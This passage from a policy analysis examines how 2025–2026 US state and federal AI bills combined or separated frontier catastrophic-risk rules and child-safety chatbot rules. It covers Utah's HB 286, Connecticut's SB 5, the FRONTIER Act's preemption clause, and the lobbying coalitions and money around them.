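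Fiefia's floor speech contained a better argument for joining the subjects. If a company rushed out a chatbot without following its own safety procedures, as he alleged OpenAI did in Raine's case, it might do the same with a model that could help someone build a weapon. A duty to publish safety procedures and follow them addresses both failures. The bill's child-protection duties would also have applied to OpenAI.

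Some of the bill's supporters nevertheless emphasized children far more than catastrophe. ARI's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, a statement from an advocacy group, put child safety in its headline and mentioned the catastrophic-risk duties only as plans for mitigating cybersecurity threats. The campaign's poll also combined the two subjects, finding that 90% of Utah voters supported requiring developers to adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". A voter who cared only about children could have said yes, so it's unclear from the poll how many wanted frontier AI rules.

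### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut took a broader approach. In 2025 a bill to regulate high-risk AI passed the state Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it as a danger to innovation. The next year legislators wrote SB 5, a 39-section bill of narrower measures. It set rules for companion chatbots, social media, hiring software and the labeling of AI-generated content, and added programs that the governor and industry might welcome, such as a plan to let companies test products under lighter regulation.

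Connecticut's Senate passed the bill 32 to 4 and its House passed it 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Governor Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026.

The frontier part takes its main terms from California and New York law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that this part requires no published safety framework, transparency reports or incident reports. It does protect covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. By January 2027, large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel like the one California requires and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

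Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026) calls these whistleblower requirements "extensive". They are detailed, but the public and the state learn little from them unless an employee decides to report outside the company. Many leading developers are based in California, where SB 53 already protects employees with similar jobs, so Connecticut's version probably adds only modestly to existing law.

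According to Connecticut OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an official analysis of the committee's version of the bill, a frontier developer that broke the whistleblower rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. An operator that gave a minor a prohibited chatbot would have faced up to $25,000, and the family could have sued. That version also included one substantial frontier duty, which required a large developer that confirmed an employee's report of catastrophic danger to act immediately to eliminate the danger. If this duty survived in the final law, the frontier part is stronger than it looks from the penalties alone.

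The April version of the bill already lacked safety plans and incident reports, so negotiators did not remove a set of frontier AI rules to save the chatbot rules, at least after the committee stage. They did weaken enforcement of the chatbot rules by removing the right to sue that the committee had approved for families. Under the final law, only the attorney general can enforce those rules.

### Combined bills against separate ones

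The table compares bills that joined catastrophic risk and child protection with bills on only one of those subjects. Most of the 2026 outcomes come from Public Citizen's list, which was current on 20 May. The list shows that Nebraska legislators merged one chatbot bill, LB 1185, into another, LB 525, and enacted it, while the state's bill covering both subjects failed.

| State | Combined bill | Frontier-only bill | Chatbot bill without frontier duties |
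|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286: set aside in the House | – | HB 438: passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska | LB 1083: failed | – | LB 525: enacted |
| Tennessee | HB 1898: passed the House; no Senate passage listed by 20 May | – | HB 1455 and HB 1946: passed both houses |
| Illinois | SB 3261 and HB 4705: stalled | SB 315: passed both houses | SB 3262 and SB 3368: not passed by 20 May |
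| Connecticut | SB 5: enacted, with frontier whistleblower rules only | – | SB 86: failed |
| California | – | SB 53: enacted | SB 243: enacted in 2025. SB 1119: passed the Senate by 20 May 2026, signed that September |
| New York | – | RAISE Act: enacted | Two laws enacted |
| Massachusetts | – | S 2630: not law by July 2026 | – |
| Michigan | – | HB 4668: not law by July 2026 | SB 760: passed the Senate |

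Frontier-only bills have a better record than combined bills, but the states differ too much for a simple comparison. California, New York and Illinois are large states under Democratic control. Republicans dominate the legislatures of Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and the White House had more influence over legislators of its own party. None of those three states had a well-known frontier-only bill for comparison. A bill only about catastrophic risk might not have won a unanimous committee vote in Utah.

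The Tennessee House provides the best evidence that combining frontier-AI and child-protection duties can help a bill pass. The Republican-controlled chamber passed a bill that originally included both, and no Republican chamber is known to have passed a frontier-only bill. If amendments removed the frontier duties before the vote, however, the bill's passage would be evidence of the opposite.

Illinois allows the fairest comparison, because the same legislators considered both kinds of bill in the same year. HB 4705 went back to the House Rules Committee on 27 March and did not move again, although ten representatives added their names to it on 8 May. SB 315 passed with an audit requirement and no child-protection provisions, so a frontier bill there did not need child protection to pass. It is harder to tell whether including child protection hurt a bill's chances, because the combined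 Senate bill also banned deploying dangerous models and covered many smaller chatbot companies, which gave more businesses a reason to oppose it, and OpenAI had endorsed SB 315.

### When attached provisions survive

Political scientists have studied a similar tactic in Congress. Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) explains that omnibus bills, which package many measures together, often have a core with wide support. Members who dislike an addition may still vote for the package because they want the rest. The tactic works best when the core is hard to vote against and the additions attract little attention.

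SB 5 fits this description reasonably well. It had something for many groups, and its whistleblower section placed modest burdens on a few companies, so opponents had little reason to risk the whole package over it. Such modest requirements also limit what the law can do about catastrophic risk.

HB 286 had only two main subjects, so it was hardly an omnibus bill. Its frontier duties were too prominent to escape notice, especially after the White House singled out the bill. Legislators also did not need HB 286 to protect children. Fiefia had introduced a separate chatbot bill, HB 438, which his colleagues could support without accepting the frontier duties, and 68 of them voted for it.

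## Does exempting child safety from federal preemption leave frontier laws exposed?

Exempting child safety from federal preemption leaves frontier laws legally exposed, but they still have political defenders. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would override the central duties in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while sparing state laws that protect minors from chatbots. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and the bill's Democratic author was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stand.

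### How an exemption could remove defenders

Child safety can displace frontier safety even if nobody opposes frontier safety. Suppose 45 of 100 senators want to override all state AI laws, 40 object mainly because of children, and 15 object for other reasons, including catastrophic risk. The proposal fails, 45 to 55. If its sponsors then exempt child safety and half of the 40 switch sides, it passes, 65 to 35. The 20 senators who switched got what they wanted and may never have thought about frontier models.

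This works only if those senators care almost only about protecting children and trust the exemption. A senator who expects companies to argue in court that a chatbot law is really a rule about AI development has good reason to keep voting no. If the exemption does win votes this way, opposition should shrink once a proposal includes it, and shrink most when the exemption is clearly worded.

### The defeats of 2025

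Senator Ted Cruz led the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill that the House passed 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems but exempted laws that imposed criminal penalties. The exemption would probably have protected a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes but not a chatbot law enforced through civil suits.

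Child-safety objections mattered most at the end. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium that exempted state laws on children's online safety unless they unduly burdened AI. She soon withdrew her support because she thought the wording could still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

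Senators valued state AI laws less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for the amendment once he had lost, and some senators disliked overriding the states on any subject. The vote also does not show whether senators would have accepted a moratorium on frontier laws alone.

Cruz insisted in September that his idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Neither chamber voted on the proposal separately, so it is hard to tell how much child safety contributed to its defeat.

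President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order. It directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would not override state child-safety laws, but this exemption did not restrict the task force's lawsuits.

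A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argued that this order had little legal force. But lawsuits can pressure a state before any court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it before a judge decided either case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency had no such power.

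### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

The White House published its plan for a statute on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. It also said that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Frontier safety laws mostly regulate development, so under this plan they would have been the easiest state laws to override, and no new federal regulator would have taken over the oversight.

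The exemption for children was narrower than it sounded because it covered only "generally applicable" child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A ban on possessing such material is generally applicable because it binds everyone. But California's SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots, so a company could argue that the law was not exempt.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn returned to the issue that month with a draft she called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption with protections for children, creators, conservatives and communities. In the table of contents her office published, preemption appears near the end, in Section 1701, after titles on copyright, the labeling of AI content and the government's use of AI.

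Unlike an exemption, which leaves states free to protect children, Blackburn's draft offered federal protection in return for giving up some state power. This is consistent with her 2025 argument that Congress should protect children before blocking state laws. Other legislators who opposed the moratorium for children's sake could accept the same bargain without considering what her bill would do to frontier laws.

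### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed a different trade, in which the federal government would take over frontier safety instead of leaving it alone.

The draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Future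 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists what developers would have faced in return, including transparency and incident-reporting duties, whistleblower protections and a system of independent verification.

The draft would probably have spared most chatbot laws, because they regulate a product that people are already using. Opposition was still strong, which suggests that child safety was not the only reason to defend state law. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to demand that it remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge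 also objected, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft even as a starting point for talks.

Still, many of these opponents were defending other interests rather than frontier laws as such. The legislators warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state laws, and a Massachusetts state senator who joined a similar appeal worried about data privacy. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption, partly because states had done more to protect children and consumers. The clause was vague enough to threaten many interests, which kept its opponents together. A clause that clearly affected only frontier laws might face less opposition.

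### What the FRONTIER Act would override

Obernolte and Trahan broke up the draft in July and moved its safety rules into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists five sponsors, three Republicans and two Democrats. The text in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the broad clause about AI development with a much more precise one. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

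- disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk
- audits or other outside checks of that work
- reporting safety incidents to a government

Section 9(c) preserves state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harm caused by using AI, including laws on sexual content, self-harm, exploitation, age verification and parental controls. States could also keep general laws that don't target AI developers, most rules for people and companies that use AI, and rules for their own agencies.

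The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The table applies the July text to state provisions, though a court might disagree about the less certain ones.

| State provision | Likely result under Section 9 |
|---|---|
| Publishing a catastrophic-risk framework (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Overridden |
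| Reporting frontier incidents to a state office (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Overridden |
| Independent audits of frontier developers (SB 315) | Overridden |
| Independent audits of chatbots' safety for children (California's Adam's Law) | Preserved |
| Age checks and limits on self-harm content (several chatbot laws) | Preserved |
| Protection of frontier whistleblowers (SB 53, Connecticut's SB 5) | Probably preserved, since it is not one of the three subjects |
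| A ban on releasing a dangerous model (in the RAISE Act until the governor removed it) | Unclear |

With child safety exempt from preemption, California could still require a company to hire an auditor to check whether its chatbot flatters teenagers, but Illinois could not require an audit of the same company's precautions against biological weapons. Broadband Breakfast notes that Section 9(b) covers the core of Utah's failed HB 286, while the exemption for minors stays in place. The bill's child protection plan would therefore have escaped preemption, and probably its whistleblower protections too, but not its public safety plan.

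In the last row of the table, states might keep the power to ban releases, because a ban is not a duty to disclose, report or undergo an audit. That result is odd, since a ban would be a stricter kind of law than any they have enacted. A developer would surely argue that a ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and a court could agree.

The word "new" may also cause trouble, because it could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones or duties that states create after the bill becomes law. The sponsors evidently intend the clause to cover existing laws, but a state could use the second reading to defend SB 53. Section 9 covers far fewer laws than the June draft's preemption, but it has no end date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

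### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan want a single standard for catastrophic risk to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Catastrophic risk suits national rules better than most subjects. An engineered virus would spread across state borders, and federal agencies have intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that state offices lack.

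Even Doug Fiefia, who sponsored HB 286 and signed the letter against the June draft, said at a debate on 1 December that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His position is some of the best evidence for the displacement mechanism, since he had fought for a state frontier law. But he opposes broad preemption and plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

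The economic argument for preemption is harder to apply to frontier laws. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so three similar laws covering a handful of very large developers could account for only a small part of it.

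CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of a patchwork at the same debate: some online safety laws make companies verify ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use for verification. He also worried about the cost to small businesses. But those are mostly problems with child-safety laws, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. The bill would remove the state AI laws that differ least from each other and apply to the fewest companies, and keep a much larger and more varied group. This makes political sense, since few members of Congress want to vote against protecting children, but it does little to make state rules more consistent.

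### What the federal duties would be worth

A supporter of frontier safety could still reasonably accept the trade, because the federal bill is stronger than the state laws in several ways.

California's SB 53 lets a company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they followed them. The largest companies, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. California and New York require neither the audit nor the outside review. Unlike California's, the bill's definition of a safety incident includes theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

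The maximum penalty would rise to $1 million per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the state maximums at $1 million to $3 million in total.

The bill would also create a power that the state frontier laws lack. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its release, its further development or even its use inside the company. The process has three steps:

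1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only after finding that the danger still exists.

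Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Challenging an order in court would not automatically suspend it.

These powers depend on officials choosing to use them. The Secretary may issue an emergency order but never has to, and the bill would prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds. The standard for judging a company's precautions is also loose. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a great deal of danger. State laws offer some protection when the federal government doesn't act. Trump canceled Biden's reporting rules on his first day in office, and California and New York had their own laws within a year. A statute is harder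 to cancel than an executive order, but an administration can decline to enforce it. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue over violations of the reporting and audit duties, though not to enforce an emergency order.

Supporters of frontier regulation disagree about whether this is a good deal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. The July bill partly answered that objection by narrowing the preemption clause. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, called the new version the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. It wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, a sensible request because the Under Secretary would have 180 days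 to write the main rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also saw an improvement, but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The federal duties are probably more useful than the current state laws if an administration enforces them, but they are less useful if it doesn't. Permanent preemption would also prevent states from making improvements such as the audits Illinois added. The federal duties therefore don't justify the preemption clause unless it expires or lets stronger state laws survive.

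### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan outlined a revised bill that adopts the second of those solutions, floor preemption, which would spare only state laws more protective than the federal one. The bill would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

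A federal floor would end most of the exposure that the July bill created, because states could keep strengthening their frontier laws. It would also give industry much less of what it wants, since a company might still face different rules in New York and Illinois. EPIC's Butler prefers a federal law as strong as the best state protections, with courts settling any direct conflicts.

It is hard to decide which law is more protective. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents but caps penalties at $3 million. A federal law might give developers more time but fine them $1 million a day. If a judge compares the two laws as a whole, New York could lose its deadline. If the judge compares them provision by provision, New York keeps its deadline and the federal penalties also apply. The bill would need to specify which comparison to make and who makes it.

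### The federal child-safety bills

Members of Congress had already proposed federal protections for children that states could strengthen. The SAFE KIDS Act, by Senators John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California, would preserve any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal one. The House's KIDS Act also sets a minimum that states may exceed.

| Bill | What it would do | Furthest known step by December 2026 |
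|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for under-18s and require age verification | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April |
| CHATBOT Act | Create family accounts, require parental consent and ban targeted advertising to minors | Introduced in the Senate in April |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Require annual independent audits, risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Introduced in the Senate |
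| KIDS Act | Make chatbots disclose that they are AI, along with wider rules for online platforms | House passed it 267 to 117 on 29 June |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Join child protection to preemption of state AI laws | Draft released in March |

None of the five bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) records the committee's vote on the GUARD Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Introduces Bills Targeting Kids’ AI Safety and Literacy* (2026) names Cruz as the CHATBOT Act's lead sponsor and ARI as one of its backers, an unusual mix because Cruz had led the moratorium on state AI laws and ARI campaigned against preemption. The displacement mechanism depends on this situation, in which the two sides could agree on children while disagreeing about everything else in state AI law.

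Sen. John Curtis's *SAFE KIDS Act* uses many of the same tools as a frontier safety law. A company would have to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children, publish a safety policy and pay for an annual audit by someone who had taken no money from a chatbot company for three years. It would also have to treat every user as a child until it verified that they were an adult. The bill covers harms such as suicide, eating disorders and sexual exploitation, but not catastrophic risk.

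Only the KIDS Act has passed a chamber, and it left out the preemption of state AI laws that many Senate Republicans and technology companies wanted, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill cleared that threshold by 11 votes. The omission counts against the idea that lawmakers readily trade frontier laws for child protection. But Senate negotiators expected to take up preemption again, so frontier laws were still at risk.

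The KIDS Act also shows that a promise to preserve stronger state laws may not reassure the states. A bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to protect children, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited their concerns when she voted against it. Senators Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal objected because the House had left out a central part of the Senate's bill, a duty for platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind.

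Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. At the debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted that anything Congress passed would be comprehensive. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and federal bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

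## Who is in the coalitions, and where do they split?

The groups pressing for AI laws mostly agree that states should be free to pass them, but they disagree about what the laws should require and who should enforce them. A company can use those disagreements to bargain with one group and leave out the rest. OpenAI tried this in January 2026, when it joined Common Sense Media in backing a California ballot measure on children and chatbots. Other child-safety groups opposed the deal, as did Encode, a sponsor of the state's frontier AI law, and the backers put the measure on hold about a month later.

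### Groups that work on children, on catastrophe or on both

Common Sense Media considers companion chatbots unsafe for minors, and its founder, Jim Steyer, has promised to pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". Fairplay, another child-safety group, emphasizes lawsuits more. It wrote a model state law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), with the Consumer Federation of America and the privacy group EPIC. The bill would treat chatbots as products, set liability standards for injuries and stop companies from using chats to target advertising.

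Social conservatives formed their own coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, in March 2026. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the alliance's policy council has members from nine organizations, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. The alliance wants state and national laws that protect children from AI and opposes companies' efforts to eliminate state protections. Its announced aims don't mention catastrophic risk.

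The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI campaign mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* identifies Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, as the wider movement's most influential donors. Both were early investors in Anthropic, and the movement's opponents say the rules it promotes would favor that company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who shares the movement's fears, thinks many of its members are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

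The Future of Life Institute has also found allies far outside this circle. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders, labor unions and a conservative think tank all endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". The headings are broad enough that someone could endorse them without sharing the movement's fear of extinction.

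Encode works on both catastrophic risk and child safety. It co-sponsored SB 53, and with Americans for Responsible Innovation it led more than 30 organizations in urging the House to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers deepfakes. It also supported Adam's Law, California's 2026 law on chatbots and children, and asked legislators to strengthen it. Neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor Adam's Law imposes duties on frontier developers, so Encode's support for them is evidence that it cares about children for their own sake. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) describes Encode's conflict with OpenAI over SB 53, in which Encode's Nathan Calvin accused the company of intimidation and of trying to weaken the bill. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined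 a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Encode has so few staff that time spent on a chatbot bill could easily come out of time for a frontier bill, and that displacement would not show up in a count of bills.

### The California ballot measure

A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Voters can pass such a measure into law without the governor or the legislature. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, then proposed a rival measure.

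CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's ballot measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would also have banned children from using certain AI systems. Each contained a clause under which the measure with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure even if most voters had approved it.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on 9 January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required companies to identify young users, block emotional manipulation and advertising aimed at children, and undergo annual independent audits, with enforcement by the attorney general, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media gave up a ban on phones in schools and a clause letting families sue major AI companies, according to a report carried by MEXC,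 a cryptocurrency exchange. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media both gained from their partnership. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was important for OpenAI's "societal license" to operate. Common Sense Media got OpenAI's support for rules that went beyond existing law, and avoided an expensive contest with a much richer opponent.

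Two California groups that had been allies of Common Sense Media, CITED and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers that the ballot measure covered only "severe harms" and could leave out the emotional distress that companion chatbots cause. John Bennett of CITED complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying together. He told KQED, in a story LAist republished as *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, that advocates usually begin with a very strong measure and use it as leverage in the legislature. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law on young people and AI, but didn't directly address the letter's objections.

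Bennett also warned that once voters had approved the measure, changing it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. A weak rule might stay in force for years while chatbots changed. Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, similarly objected to the partners' announced plan to put the rules in the state constitution.

On 12 February Encode joined Fairplay (2026) in welcoming OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with its initiative and promising to oppose any bill that copied it. But OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the initiative, and in March EPIC (2026) joined a coalition letter asking the company to do so. The coalition noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teen suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, and argued that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules".

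By then OpenAI was funding a committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to promote child-safety legislation instead. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, which relies on reporting by the San Francisco Standard, says early emails to child-safety groups did not mention OpenAI's role. At least two groups left after learning about OpenAI's funding. One nonprofit leader told the Standard the episode left "a very grimy feeling", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

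OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state on 22 January, gives the committee's name as "sponsored by OpenAI", so calling the funding "secret" is an exaggeration. The criticism of the emails still stands, because a small nonprofit deciding whether to lend its name to a child-safety campaign has little reason to search campaign-finance filings first.

The dispute ended in the legislature, as the critics had wanted. An analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee describes SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, as building on the initiative's framework. The bill kept the initiative's age checks and independent audits, and restored families' right to sue, though only for actual harm. The July version required annual audits and made companies notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of several kinds of harm. Legislators later softened the bill, so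 the final law requires an audit every two years and limits notices to parents mainly to imminent self-harm.

The Assembly passed the bill 64 to 4. OpenAI's earlier deal with Common Sense Media may have helped, because it would have been awkward for the company to oppose audits it had accepted in January. But the critics were right that the legislature could get more than the partners had agreed to, at least on lawsuits.

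None of the versions dealt with catastrophic risk. Encode could join the fight on child-safety grounds, but winning it did not directly advance frontier safety.

### Did companies write the states' chatbot bills?

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 that chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska were strikingly similar to a recently passed Oregon law. They differed from it in three ways that could help companies:

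- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could cover products from Google and Meta.
- They limited lawsuits, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a minor. Arizona's extra duties applied only to an "account holder" who was a minor, so a child using a chatbot without an account might get no extra protection.

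Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that includes Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

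The similarities between the bills are good evidence of a common source. Legislators often copy other states' laws, but the Oregon law can't be the source of exemptions it didn't contain. Google's role is less certain. It supported three bills and made suggestions in Hawaii, which shows that it tried to shape the legislation but not that it wrote the first draft. Bills can also become alike because a company repeats the same request in several states, which is roughly what Bagchi described.

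The bills did well. Nebraska's became law on 14 April as part of another bill, though Transformer had expected it to die in committee. Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws*, Colorado and Georgia also had chatbot laws by June. Legislators may have changed the contested provisions before passing the bills, and one of Transformer's sources expected an attempt to remove the exemptions in Colorado.

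Advocates use template bills too. More than 70 organizations endorsed the People-First bill, and legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions of it by February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The bill's drafters were also talking to lawmakers in eight other states. The main difference is that they published the bill under their own names, so legislators who receive it know whose interests it serves.

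Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was following the Hawaii bill, feared that legislators would pass a weak law and "feel like they did their job". A weak child-safety law may displace a stronger one, because legislators who believe they have dealt with chatbots may be slow to return to them. Passing a chatbot law may similarly make legislators feel they have dealt with AI as a whole.

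### Money and messages

Leading the Future, the super PAC that spent millions against Alex Bores in New York, is the largest spender identified here. Its opponents often overstate Andreessen Horowitz's share of the money. For example, the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026) says that the firm put in $100 million, but that is the size of the whole fund, including other donors' contributions. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported Bores.

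| Organization | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $100 million | Size of the super PAC |
| Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic's gift only |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | $10 million | OpenAI's pledge |
| Alliance for a Better Future | At least $10 million | Planned spending in 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month | Planned grants for media about AI |

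Opponents of strict regulation appear to have more to spend on elections than its supporters, though these amounts are not directly comparable because pledged money may never be spent on advertisements.

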